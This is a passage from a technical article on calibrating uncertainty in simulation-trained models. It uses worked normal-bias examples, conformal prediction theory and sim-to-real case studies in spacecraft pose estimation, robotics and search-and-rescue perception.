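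A method can also cover the data without covering the true $\theta$. Prediction-centred inference accounts for errors that prevent any single $\theta$ from reproducing the observations, but the sensor's simulator reproduces the observations perfectly when $\theta$ is 1 too low. With enough readings, the method would concentrate on that value, as the usual posterior does. It would then predict new readings correctly, but its interval would almost never include the true $\theta$.

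## When wider uncertainty restores coverage and when it does not

Almost every method described so far requires someone to decide how much uncertainty to add. Delaunoy prefers too much to too little, based on the philosopher Karl Popper's account of how science progresses, in which data can refute a model but never verify it. Scientists who trust an interval that is too narrow may discard a valid model and stop exploring in that direction. If the interval is too wide, later data may still rule out the wrong values it includes.

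Overly wide intervals are also a problem because they exclude fewer wrong values. Suppose a prediction is calibrated, with a standard deviation of 1, and a wrong value lies 4 units from the truth. The 95% interval excludes that value in 98% of experiments. If a cautious user doubles the interval's width, this falls to 53%, and the user then needs four times as many readings to get back to the original width.

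Delaunoy also cautions that coverage tests average over many observations, whereas a scientist usually wants a guarantee for the one at hand. Whether a posterior is conservative can also depend on the scale of the parameter. For a standard normal posterior, the 95% highest-density region runs from about −1.95 to 1.95. If the scientist studies $e^\theta$ instead of $\theta$, the region runs from 0.03 to 5.23, while converting the old endpoints gives 0.14 to 7.02. The two regions exclude different values, so such a change of scale can make a conservative posterior overconfident. Delaunoy suggests choosing a scale on which a flat distribution matches what experts would call uncertain. He also suggests treating an apparently refuted model as improbable rather than impossible, since the refutation rests on approximations.

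The case for widening a simulation-trained model's predictive uncertainty depends on four further premises. The main fault must be that the prediction is too narrow, not that it is in the wrong place. The wider region must include the true value. It must be possible to choose the width without labelled real data. And the wider prediction must still be useful.

### Bias and width in a normal example

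Let the model predict a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On real data, suppose that the true value differs from the centre of the prediction by a bias $b$ plus normal noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. The stated spread is then right, and only the location is wrong. Multiplying the width by $k$ gives a 95% interval that extends $1.96k$ on either side of the centre. It contains the true value when the bias and the noise add up to something between $-1.96k$ and $1.96k$, so

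$$\text{coverage}=\Phi(1.96k-b)-\Phi(-1.96k-b),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The formula gives:

| Bias $b$ | Coverage at $k=1$ | Coverage at $k=1.5$ | Coverage at $k=2$ | $k$ needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 83% | 97% | 99.8% | 1.35 |
| 2 | 48% | 83% | 97% | 1.86 |
| 3 | 15% | 48% | 82% | 2.37 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2% | 14% | 3.39 |

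In this example, a large enough $k$ always restores coverage at the chosen level. For biases above about 1, the factor needed is close to $(b+1.645)/1.96$, so each further unit of bias adds about a half to $k$. Doubling every interval as a precaution protects against a bias of 2 but gives almost no protection against a bias of 5.

When the model is biased, a given widening factor corrects coverage at only one level. With $b=2$ and $k=1.86$, the 95% interval has the right coverage, but the 50% interval contains the true value only 23% of the time, because the widened distribution still peaks where the true value rarely lies. Correcting the 50% interval would take a factor of about 3. If the model had no bias and the real errors were simply twice as large as stated, $k=2$ would correct every level. Comparing the factors needed at two levels can therefore help distinguish a shared bias from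 intervals that are simply too narrow, but this requires known true values.

Widening suits bias that varies from case to case, since no single correction would remove it. Suppose that each real object has its own offset, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. The errors across all objects are then normal with variance $1+\tau^2$, and widening by $k=\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$ restores average coverage at every level. Coverage is still too low for objects with large offsets and too high for those with small ones.

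Coverage takes no account of how informative the interval is, but the log score does. The average log density at the true value is, up to a constant,

$$-\log k-\frac{1+b^2}{2k^2}.$$

Doubling the width therefore changes the score by $-\log 2+\tfrac38(1+b^2)$. The score falls by 0.32 nats (the unit of a log score with natural logarithms) without bias and rises by 1.18 nats with a bias of 2. It doesn't change at a bias of about 0.92.

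These figures give the best argument for widening when the bias is unknown. Suppose the user thinks the bias is either 0 or 2. Doubling the width raises the expected score if the chance of a bias of 2 is above about 21%. Widening can therefore be worthwhile even when the simulator is probably right, because an overconfident error lowers the score much more than an unnecessary margin does.

Even the best width recovers only part of the loss. The score is highest at $k=\sqrt{1+b^2}$. For $b=2$, this means widening by a factor of 2.24, which gains 1.20 nats. Subtracting the bias would gain 2 nats without widening the interval. The best widened prediction scores $\tfrac12\log(1+b^2)$ nats lower than the corrected one.

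### More data makes the same bias harder to cover

In most applications the simulator's error has a fixed size, while the stated uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, so $b$, the bias divided by the stated standard deviation, grows. For example, suppose a sensor's readings have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator's error shifts the estimate by 0.5. With $n$ readings the stated standard deviation is $1/\sqrt n$, so $b=0.5\sqrt n$, which is 2 for 16 readings and 5 for 100.

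| Readings $n$ | $b$ | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Its half-width | $k$ needed for 95% | Half-width needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 83% | 0.98 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| 16 | 2 | 48% | 0.49 | 1.86 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.20 | 3.39 | 0.66 |
| 400 | 10 | practically 0 | 0.10 | 5.94 | 0.58 |

As the number of readings grows, the half-width needed falls slowly towards 0.5, the size of the bias, but never below it. The ordinary interval shrinks towards zero, so $k$ has to keep growing. A factor chosen for experiments with 16 readings is therefore too small for experiments with 100.

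Statisticians call this shrinking "posterior contraction", and the value that a wrong model's posterior settles on is its "pseudo-true value". *Bayesian Estimation and Comparison of Moment Condition Models* (2016) plots an example in which a location parameter has to meet two conditions that the true distribution cannot satisfy together. The true value is 0, but as the number of observations grows from 250 to 5,000, the posterior tightens around a value of about −0.056. The error is small, but with enough data the posterior will exclude the true value.

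Posteriors from methods designed to be robust also contract. Shen and colleagues explain why for generalised Bayesian methods, which replace the likelihood with another measure of fit, often one that discounts outliers. As observations accumulate, the fit to the data counts for more while the prior's influence stays the same or weakens, so the posterior settles on a single value.

Correcting the posterior's width does not solve the problem if the correction targets the pseudo-true value, which is the value the posterior settles on under misspecification. A Bayesian region can have the wrong width even as an interval for that value, a general point made in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023). *Bayesian Estimation and Comparison of Conditional Moment Models* (2021) measured the coverage of a 90% region over 100 repetitions and found 86% with 250 observations and 80%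 with 1,000, compared with about 90% for a correct model. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the size of the decline is uncertain. These regions appear to be centred correctly on the pseudo-true value, so the shortfall seems to come from their width.

Econometricians often repair such a shortfall with "sandwich" standard errors, which estimate the spread from the data instead of relying on the model's assumptions. The repaired interval covers the pseudo-true value at the stated rate. Whether it covers the true value depends on the distance between the two, which the standard error does not measure.

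### Choosing the width without labelled data

Misfit between model and data puts a lower limit on how wrong the model is but no upper limit, so a user without true values cannot infer the size of the bias from misfit alone. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) study this problem for linear economic models in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*. They assume that the researcher knows the distribution of the data perfectly, so there is no sampling noise. Even then, if the model may be wrong in any way at all, the data provide no information about $\theta$, as with an unrestricted discrepancy term.

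One response is to assume such a limit. Suppose two instruments that should both measure $\theta$ give readings of 10 and 12, and the researcher assumes that their squared errors add up to at most 10. Then $\theta$ can lie anywhere from 9 to 13. If the readings had been 9 and 13, the same assumption would allow only 10 to 12, because the disagreement accounts for most of the permitted error. With readings of 8 and 14, no value of $\theta$ satisfies the assumption. The interval thus gets shorter as the evidence against the model gets stronger, which Andrews and colleagues call counter-intuitive.

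Their own intervals are more sensible. Each is centred on the pseudo-true value, and its width is proportional to the square root of the remaining misfit, so the width doubles when the readings change from 10 and 12 to 9 and 13. The researcher sets no limit on the error. The intervals have the right average coverage under a class of priors that treat the errors as equally likely to point in any direction, once the researcher has put the errors on a common scale.

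Whether widening protects against a simulator's bias depends on that condition. If both instruments read 1 too high, they agree, the misfit is zero and the interval collapses to a single wrong value. Under the prior, such a shared error is no more likely than any other pattern, so cases where the interval is wider than necessary offset these failures on average. A user with one simulator, whose errors follow from specific missing physics, has little reason to rely on that average. In the earlier example of the sensor with the imaginary offset, the simulator can match the readings perfectly, so a rule based on misfit would add no width.

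Without true values, choosing $k$ therefore requires judging how large the hidden bias could be. The error models in the previous section make this judgement explicit, but most provide no way to check the result. Some experts can make a good guess. For example, an engineer who has compared earlier versions of a simulator with experiments may know that its output is usually within a few percent of the measured values.

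### A margin can hide what the data contain

Excess width can also go unnoticed. Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026), in *Coverage is not enough*, studied the cosmological parameter $f_{\rm NL}$, which describes how far the density fluctuations of the early universe departed from a normal distribution. They trained and validated a neural ratio estimator on up to 1,000 simulations with $f_{\rm NL}$ between −300 and 300. They then compared its posteriors with those of a conventional likelihood-based method on 1,000 separate simulations that all had $f_{\rm NL}=0$.

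The network received two summaries. The power spectrum uses 7 numbers to describe how strongly matter clusters at each scale, and the bispectrum uses 62 to describe how triples of waves combine. Adding a second summary should, on average, sharpen the posterior or leave it unchanged. But with both summaries, the network was often underconfident and could constrain $f_{\rm NL}$ less tightly than with either one alone, even though it had passed the standard coverage tests.

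Part of the explanation is that those tests average over the whole range of $f_{\rm NL}$, whereas the universe has one value. In the average, posteriors that are too wide near zero can offset posteriors that are too narrow elsewhere. Alokda and colleagues worked entirely with simulations, so their result concerns the network's own error, not misspecification. It still weakens the idea that conservative inference is harmless, because a cosmologist who relied on those posteriors could conclude that the bispectrum adds no information and drop a useful measurement.

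### A spacecraft's orientation under real light

All four premises hold in a spacecraft navigation study, *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026), which trained networks to estimate a satellite's position and orientation from a single image. There are almost no labelled photographs of any particular satellite in orbit, so developers rely on simulated ones. The study used SPEED+, a public dataset with about 60,000 synthetic images of a satellite called Tango and about 9,500 real images of a physical mock-up.

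The real images come in two sets. The lightbox set uses diffuse light to imitate sunlight reflected from the Earth, and the sunlamp set uses a narrow beam to imitate direct sunlight. The synthetic and real images have similar distributions of distance to the satellite, so the simulator's main fault is in how things look. It shades foil and metal with a fast approximate formula, and it doesn't reproduce the sharp reflections, hard shadows and saturated pixels that a real camera records.

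Dolgov trained the estimator on 28,000 synthetic images and used no real ones for training or tuning. The estimator was a standard image network, already trained on ordinary photographs, with a small network added to output the position and orientation. In the first variant described here, training also adjusted the last stage of the image network, and the images had no artificial lighting changes. Dolgov trained this variant three times from different random starting points.

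Next came the uncertainty. For each trained network, Dolgov took 1,000 fresh synthetic images and found the angle that contained 90% of the rotation errors, with a small correction for the finite sample. This angle defines a cone around every predicted orientation, between 0.46 and 0.54 radians wide from centre to edge, or roughly 30 degrees. On another 1,000 synthetic images the cone worked as intended. On the real images it failed:

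| Test images | Mean rotation error (radians) | Coverage of the 90% cone | Factor needed for 90% | Cone needed (radians) | Share of all orientations inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.32 | 89–90% | 1.0–1.1 | 0.5–0.6 | under 1% |
| Lightbox | 1.17 | 21–27% | 4.7–5.5 | 2.5–2.6 | 59–65% |
| Sunlamp | 1.53 | 9–13% | 5.2–6.1 | 2.8 | 78–80% |

The last column follows from a short calculation. Two orientations differ by a rotation through some angle between 0 and $\pi$. If one of them is completely random, that angle has density $(1-\cos\theta)/\pi$, and integrating from 0 to $t$ gives the share of orientations within $t$ of a prediction:

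$$F(t)=\frac{t-\sin t}{\pi}.$$

The original cone of about 0.5 radians contains about 0.7% of all orientations, and a cone of 2.79 radians contains 78%. Making the angle 5 or 6 times larger therefore leaves more than 100 times as many possible orientations. For small angles, $F(t)$ is close to $t^3/6\pi$, so doubling the angle admits about eight times as many orientations.

Under the harsh lamp, the trained network needs a cone of 2.8 radians for 90% coverage, only slightly narrower than the roughly 2.98 radians that random guessing would need. Widening restores the stated coverage, as it must in the normal example, but the widened cone excludes little more than orientations nearly a half turn from the predicted one.

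The network still did better than chance under the lamp. Its mean error was 1.53 radians, well below the 2.21 of random guessing, and its narrow cone contained the true rotation more than ten times as often as chance would. The problem is the tail of large errors. Dolgov checked whether the network had mistaken the satellite for a flipped copy of itself, which would have put many errors near $\pi$, and found fewer there than guessing would produce. The errors were spread over a wide range, so widening the cone is the right kind of remedy for the rotations, but the cone becomes too wide to be useful.

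Position errors have a different structure. The 90% region was a sphere with a radius of about 0.4 metres, and it covered 14–18% of the true positions under the lamp. Restoring 90% coverage would take a radius 11 to 13 times larger, between 4 and 5 metres, although the satellite is only about 6 metres away on average. Under the lamp, the estimated distance hardly changed with the true distance, so the networks placed far targets much too close. Coverage fell from 58% for the nearest fifth of targets to 0.1% for the farthest fifth. A single widening factor large enough for the far targets would make the regions for near targets much larger than necessary. The bias varies regularly with distance, and better distance estimates would remove much of it.

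Choosing a network by its coverage on real images, or by the widening factor needed to restore that coverage, would have favored the less informative one. In another variant, Dolgov kept the whole image network fixed and trained only the small network on top. This variant's cones already measured 2.16 to 2.30 radians on synthetic images, and under the lamp they contained 53–59% of the true orientations, compared with 9–13% for the better-trained variant. But cones of that size would contain 42–49% of orientations by chance. The factor needed to restore coverage was only about 1.3 because the cones had little room left to widen.

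Preparing the network for real images without labels helped only partly. Random changes in brightness, contrast, blur and glare raised coverage to 33–38% in diffuse light, but only to 13–15% under the lamp. Dolgov also re-estimated some of the unmodified network's internal averages on unlabelled real images. This reduced the errors but left the cones the same width, and coverage was 24–29% in diffuse light and 11–15% under the lamp.

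The factors in the table were calculated from the real images' labels, which a user in orbit would not have. They range from about 1.2 to more than 13 across the networks, the two kinds of light and the two quantities, so no single factor would have suited every case. Dolgov points out that the estimator is a low-resolution diagnostic baseline and that specialised methods close much more of the gap between synthetic and real images. The exact factors are therefore specific to these networks. A better network would need less widening, and its widened predictions would rule out more possibilities.

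### What to do with a wide answer

A wide uncertainty region is useful if it changes what the user does. The simplest response is to abstain. For example, a navigation system could reject any estimate whose region exceeds the tolerance for a manoeuvre. This works only if the width varies from case to case. Dolgov's cones are the same size for every image from a given network, so a limit on width would accept all of that network's estimates or none. Multiplying all the widths of a more flexible model by $k$ pushes more cases over a fixed limit, but it keeps them in the same order, so the widths are no better at separating bad predictions from good ones.

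Another response is to take more measurements, but more readings from the same sensor can reduce coverage. In the earlier example with a bias of 0.5, suppose the user has somehow found the right factor for 16 readings, $k=1.86$. The interval extends 0.91 on either side, which is too wide for the purpose, so the user takes 84 more readings with the same sensor and keeps the factor. The interval shrinks to 0.36 on either side, and its coverage drops from 95% to 9% because the posterior concentrates around the biased value. Readings from a different kind of instrument, with a different error, could have exposed the bias.

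In robotics, a system can also hand control to something simpler. Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, combined a policy learned in simulation with a controller that engineers had written by hand. A policy is a rule that turns what the robot senses into an action. The handwritten controller was slow and clumsy but rarely failed. An ensemble of learned policies supplied a mean action $\mu_\pi$ and a variance $\sigma_\pi^2$, which grows when the policies disagree. The controller supplied $\mu_\psi$ and $\sigma_\psi^2$. The robot's average action gave the policies a weight $w$ and the controller the rest:

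$$\mu=w\,\mu_\pi+(1-w)\,\mu_\psi,\qquad w=\frac{1/\sigma_\pi^2}{1/\sigma_\pi^2+1/\sigma_\psi^2}.$$

Suppose the policies output a speed of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the controller outputs 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The combined speed is 0.9. If the policies' standard deviation rises to 0.9, the combined speed falls to 0.1. Control shifts gradually from the policies to the controller, which avoids the jerky movements that Rana and colleagues attribute to abrupt switching.

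They tested this on a wheeled robot in a cluttered office, along two routes. The learned policy alone collided with something on both. The handwritten controller completed them in 274 and 277 seconds, and the combination took 135 and 117. On a robot arm that had to reach ten goals, the learned policy succeeded 78.6% of the time, while the controller and the combination both reached 98.2%. The arm had trained only on goals in one region. In three examples with goals outside that region, the learned policy failed every time, while the combination followed the controller and succeeded, though with less agile movements.

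Two office routes are very little evidence, but the experiment shows how a prediction with wide uncertainty can be useful even when it contains almost no information about the right action. It was useful because Rana and colleagues could fall back on a controller that worked nearly everywhere, which a spacecraft or a doctor may not have. High uncertainty also did not always signal danger. The arm's policies disagreed at the start of each reach, when several paths to the goal were equally good.

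Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-CHEM*, applied a similar idea to laboratory robots that lift vials, move them between instruments and insert them into racks. They recorded 10 human demonstrations per task in simulation, expanded these to 4,000 by computer, and trained 15 networks, each on a random quarter of the set. For each of the robot's seven action components, they set a threshold at a chosen percentile of the networks' variance during successful runs. A rule-based controller takes over when the variance exceeds the threshold several times within a short window in more than two components.

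Jones and colleagues report more successful runs and fewer serious safety violations than with a single learned policy, and they demonstrated the system on a physical arm without further training. Their threshold only detects whether disagreement between the networks is unusual compared with runs that went well. The networks' predicted uncertainty therefore does not have to be calibrated, and multiplying it by a constant would make no difference once the threshold was reset. But disagreement must rise when the robot is about to fail. If the networks have all learned the same error from the same simulator, their disagreement may stay low, and the robot would then continue.

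## Adjusting the uncertainty on a small real sample

As few as ten real observations with known true values can show whether a model's intervals are far too narrow. Post-hoc calibration uses such observations, called a calibration set, to adjust a trained model's stated uncertainty without retraining it. The user can then measure how large the model's errors are on real data instead of guessing. How well this works depends on the number of labelled observations and on whether later observations resemble them.

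### Scaling the width

Suppose the model predicts a normal distribution with mean $m(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$ for a real observation $y$. For each of the $n$ calibration cases, the user divides the error by the stated standard deviation to get the standardised error $z_i=(\theta_i-m(y_i))/s(y_i)$. If the stated uncertainty is right, the squares of these errors average about 1. The estimated inflation factor is therefore

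$$\hat k=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i^2},$$

and the user multiplies every later $s(y)$ by it. No other common factor gives the calibration cases a higher average log density. If ten wind-tunnel runs have a mean squared standardised error of 9, for example, the user triples every stated standard deviation.

With normally distributed errors centred on zero, the relative standard error of $\hat k$ is about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, which is 22% with 10 cases and 5% with 200. A factor 22% too small turns a 95% interval into an 87% one. Over many calibration sets of 10 cases, the coverage averages 92%. Student's t distribution accounts for the error in $\hat k$ by using 2.23 scaled standard deviations on either side instead of 1.96, which brings the average back to 95%.

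Squaring the errors makes the estimate sensitive to outliers. If 19 of 20 cases have a mean square of 1 and the last one lies 10 standard deviations out, $\hat k$ is 2.4, so one case more than doubles the width of every later interval. That case may be a labelling mistake or the only sign of a failure that affects 5% of cases, and 20 cases are too few to tell which.

A constant bias of $b$ stated standard deviations raises the mean squared standardized error to $1+b^2$. For $b=2$, the method multiplies the stated standard deviation by about 2.24, which gives the width with the best log score. The nominal 95% interval then contains the true value 99% of the time, but the 50% interval contains it only 31% of the time.

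A user who needs one particular level can instead tune the width until the coverage at that level is right. Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, do this for a statistical model that predicts the next value $v$ from earlier ones. They raise the model's density to a power $\eta$, the learning rate, before averaging over the posterior for the model's parameters $\psi$:

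$$f_\eta(v)\propto\int p(v\mid\psi)^{\eta}\,p(\psi\mid\text{data})\,d\psi.$$

Raising the density to a power below 1 flattens it and widens the prediction. Tempering the posterior for $\psi$ would not correct the prediction's width, because a tempered posterior still contracts and leaves that width at the wrong value the model gives.

The generalised predictive calibration algorithm sets $\eta$ by resampling the data many times with replacement. For each resample, it computes an upper prediction limit and the share of the original observations below it. The average share estimates the coverage. The algorithm raises $\eta$ if this estimate is too high and lowers it if it is too low, in ever smaller steps, until the estimate matches the target.

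When the model and the data are both normal and only the spread is wrong, the correct $\eta$ is $1/k^2$. In one simulated test where the correct value was 0.4, the algorithm selected 0.425 on average from 100 observations, and its 95% limits had 95.2% coverage. In a harder test, a gamma distribution was fitted to log-normal data, which have a much heavier tail. Calibration raised the coverage of the 95% limit from 87.6% to 94.3%, but the best $\eta$ fell from 0.67 for the 90% limit to 0.32 for the 99% limit.

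The direction of the correction can also differ between limits. For a normal model and data from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, Wu and Martin derive a formula for the right $\eta$ in large samples. It implies moving the 90% limit 11% closer to the centre and the 99% limit 19% further away. They state that tuning $\eta$ cannot in general remove the bias of a wrong model. A version for regression resamples pairs of inputs and outcomes, so it could in principle use a calibration set of real observations and their true values.

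### Recalibrating a classifier

Temperature scaling divides the raw score $l_c$ of each class $c$ by one number $T$ before the classifier turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}}.$$

The user picks the $T$ that gives the correct classes in the calibration set the highest average log probability. With two classes and scores of 4 and 1, the classifier is 95% confident at $T=1$ and 73% confident at $T=3$. Changing $T$ doesn't reorder the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

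Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling. It replaces each predicted confidence with the value of a non-decreasing step function, fitted so that each step matches the accuracy observed in the calibration set. It can therefore lower a confidence of 0.95 a great deal and leave one of 0.6 unchanged, which a single temperature cannot do. However, it needs more data. If a step is fitted to 10 cases and the true accuracy there is 80%, the observed accuracy has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

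The usual measure of success is the expected calibration error (ECE). As Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, define it, one sorts $n$ predictions into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

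### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction needs no assumption about the shape of the errors, whereas scaling a normal distribution relies on them being roughly normal. The user chooses a score $S(\theta,y)$ that measures how badly a value $\theta$ fits the prediction for $y$, such as the absolute standardised error. The user then computes the score of each calibration case at its true value and takes the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $\tau$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The region for a new observation contains every $\theta$ whose score is at most $\tau$.

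Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, set out why this works. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. It follows that

$$1-\alpha\le P\big(S(\theta,y)\le\tau\big)\le1-\alpha+\frac1{n+1},$$

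where the upper bound also requires that no two scores are equal. The result holds for any model, however bad. A bad model simply gets a large $\tau$.

The rank cannot exceed $n$, so a finite region requires $n\ge(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. That means at least 9 cases for a 90% region, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With exactly 9 cases, the 90% threshold is the largest error in the set.

The guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as new cases, but a user has only one calibration set. Once it is fixed, the coverage it produces is fixed too, and may be well below the nominal level. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this coverage follows a beta distribution with variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$, or one that is more favourable. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, shows that the distribution depends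 on nothing except the nominal level and $n$, and derives a criterion for choosing $n$. The guarantee fixes only the mean, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, and the lower tail gives the chance of an unlucky calibration set. For a nominal 90% region the beta distribution gives:

| Real cases $n$ | Relative standard error of $\hat k$ | Score used as threshold | Standard deviation of the coverage | Chance of coverage below 80% |
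|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 10th smallest | 8 points | 11% |
| 20 | 16% | 19th | 6 points | 7% |
| 50 | 10% | 46th | 4 points | 2% |
| 200 | 5% | 181st | 2 points | under 0.1% |

Width scaling is slightly more precise than the conformal threshold if the errors are normal. With 50 cases, its 90% coverage varies by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for the conformal threshold. The gain is small and depends on an assumption that misspecification can easily break.

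A user who wants more assurance than average coverage provides can raise the threshold. With 50 cases, using the 49th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 46th gives a 97% chance that coverage is at least 90%. Being 95% sure of at least 90% coverage takes at least 29 cases, even with the largest score as the threshold.

### Calibrating on simulations instead

A simulator can easily produce thousands of cases for calibration. Delaunoy describes a method by Patel and colleagues that takes its calibration set from the simulator and scores each value of $\theta$ by $1/q_\phi(\theta\mid x)$. Its regions contain the values to which the network assigns a high enough density. The calibration corrects the network's approximation error on average, and the guarantee holds for new simulations.

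The ranking argument fails for real observations because real errors are usually larger than simulated ones, so a real case is more likely to land near the top of the ranking. Coverage on real data is the share of real scores below the simulated threshold, which can take any value. Chenni and colleagues measured it for a network that locates 11 landmarks on the satellite in the SPEED+ images, which Dolgov also used. Regions calibrated to 90% on synthetic images covered 80.4% of the real orientations and positions in diffuse light and 66.0% under the lamp. Regions calibrated to 70% covered only 10.4% and 1.5%.

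They then used an image-translation network, trained on synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, to make the synthetic calibration images look real. The network changed the textures and lighting but kept the satellite's outline, so the known orientation and position still applied. Calibrating on the translated images raised the coverage of the nominal 90% regions to between 92% and 94%. The regions also grew a great deal, with the typical radius of the disk around each landmark going from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111 in two example images. Nominal 70% regions still covered about 90%, so the thresholds were far from exact.

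The loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) between the scores of the repainted images and those of real ones. The repainted images therefore don't have to look perfect, as long as the model's errors on them are similar in size to its errors on real images. But checking this requires labelled real images. The translation network had also trained on the images used for testing, which Chenni and colleagues call a favourable setting.

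Weighted conformal prediction keeps the simulated cases but counts some more than others. Each case gets the weight $w(x)=p_{\text{real}}(x)/p_{\text{sim}}(x)$, which is how often such an observation occurs in reality divided by how often it occurs in simulation. The threshold is the lowest score for which the cases scoring at or below it hold a share $1-\alpha$ of the total weight, which includes the new case's own weight. If one of 100 cases has a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 1, together they provide only about as much information as 8.5 equally weighted cases.

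Reweighting the cases restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and if $\theta$ has the same distribution given the observation in simulation and in reality. Dolgov notes that the weights require overlapping domains, and synthetic and real images barely overlap. The second assumption is a bigger problem because it rules out misspecification as Wehenkel and colleagues define it. For the sensor with the imaginary offset, the simulated errors have the same distribution at every average reading. Reweighting therefore does not change the threshold, and coverage with 24 readings stays at 0.2%.

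### Two image models in a disaster arena

Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, tested several of these methods on models for search-and-rescue robots. They used 1,240 labelled images of one disaster arena, some rendered in a simulator and some photographed in a physical copy. A brain-inspired network called BCPNN classified small square patches of ground as one of four terrains. A version of the YOLO detector labelled individual pixels, leaving blank those where the model's confidence was too low.

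The study fitted every calibrator in the table below on simulated validation images, with no real labels, and applied it unchanged to 52 simulated and 72 real test images. It therefore tests whether a correction learned from simulated images carries over to real ones.

| Model | Correction | ECE on simulated images | ECE on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain classifier | None | 0.385 | 0.403 |
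| Terrain classifier | Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| Terrain classifier | Isotonic regression | 0.044 | 0.071 |
| Pixel labeller | None | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| Pixel labeller | Temperature scaling | 0.201 | 0.642 |
| Pixel labeller | Isotonic regression | 0.301 | 0.248 |

Isotonic regression cut the terrain classifier's ECE on real images by 82%, and temperature scaling did slightly better. But the classifier had been almost equally overconfident on simulated images. When Argüello Ron and colleagues accounted for the similarity between patches from the same photograph, they could not distinguish its uncorrected ECE on real images from that on simulated ones. The calibrators therefore corrected overconfidence that the network showed on both kinds of image, and the move from simulated to real images had added little to it.

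The pixel labeller shows how a temperature fitted in simulation can fail when real images differ from simulated ones. On real images it labelled only 1.0% of the pixels, down from 6.0% in simulation, and it was right on 98.5% of those it was scored on. Its low ECE of 0.035 therefore covers only a small part of each scene. The model had been far too confident in simulation, so the fitted temperature was high, about 19. On the real pixels, which were nearly all correct, that temperature pushed confidence far below accuracy and raised the ECE 18-fold. A few dozen labelled real photographs would probably have revealed the mistake.

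They also tried conformal prediction on the terrain classifier, using sets of classes instead of intervals. The split and weighted methods returned all five of the model's output classes for every patch, at every level tested, so coverage was 100% but the sets contained no information. This was because the classifier gives nearly all its probability to one class even when it is wrong. As a result, 87% of the calibration scores were at the maximum possible value, and so was the threshold. The same thing happened on simulated test images.

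Softening the probabilities with a temperature before computing the scores helped somewhat. At a nominal 90%, the sets then covered 93.0% of real patches and contained 4.0 of the five classes on average. Coverage on simulated patches was 86.2%, although the calibration set also came from the simulator. One arena and 72 real photographs are too few to rank the methods, but they do show that the same correction can help one model and make another much worse.

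### What average coverage hides

A region with correct overall coverage can still have the wrong coverage for an identifiable group of cases. Suppose that half of all real cases have no bias and half have a bias of 5 stated standard deviations. By the bias-and-width formula, multiplying every width by 3.2 gives 95% coverage overall, and coverage measured on a calibration set would agree. But coverage is nearly 100% in the unbiased half, where the intervals are more than three times as wide as necessary, and only 90% in the biased half, where 10% of intervals miss instead of the nominal 5%.

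A 90% region can fail to contain the true value for every member of a group that makes up a tenth of the population and still meet its overall coverage guarantee.

Dolgov found such gaps on synthetic images, even though the overall coverage was right. A sphere of fixed radius, calibrated to contain 90% of the satellite's true positions, contained 92.9% of them for the nearest fifth of targets and 80.9% for the farthest fifth. Making the radius proportional to the distance also gave the right overall coverage but reversed the pattern, with 73.9% for the nearest fifth and 96.4% for the farthest.

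No method can close such gaps completely. Delaunoy cites Vovk's result that, without assumptions about the distribution, coverage cannot be guaranteed for each individual observation if observations can take a continuous range of values. Users can, however, calibrate separately within a few groups chosen in advance, such as near and far targets. Each group then needs its own 9 labelled cases for a finite 90% region, or 50 to keep the coverage within about 4 points. Five groups at that precision need 250 labelled cases.

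### Subtracting a constant bias

Squaring the errors throws away their signs. If nine of ten errors point the same way, the calibration set contains evidence of a bias, and the user can subtract it. Let $\bar z$ be the average standardised error and $s_z$ the standard deviation of the errors around that average. If the bias is constant and the rest of the error is normal, the interval

$$m(y)+s(y)\left(\bar z\pm t\,s_z\sqrt{1+\tfrac1n}\right)$$

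has exactly the nominal coverage, averaged over calibration sets. Here $t$ is the quantile of Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, and the square root allows for the error in $\bar z$. When the stated spread is right, the 95% interval is typically wider than the model's own by these factors:

| Real cases $n$ | Width factor after subtracting the estimated bias |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.55 |
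| 10 | 1.21 |
| 20 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 1.04 |

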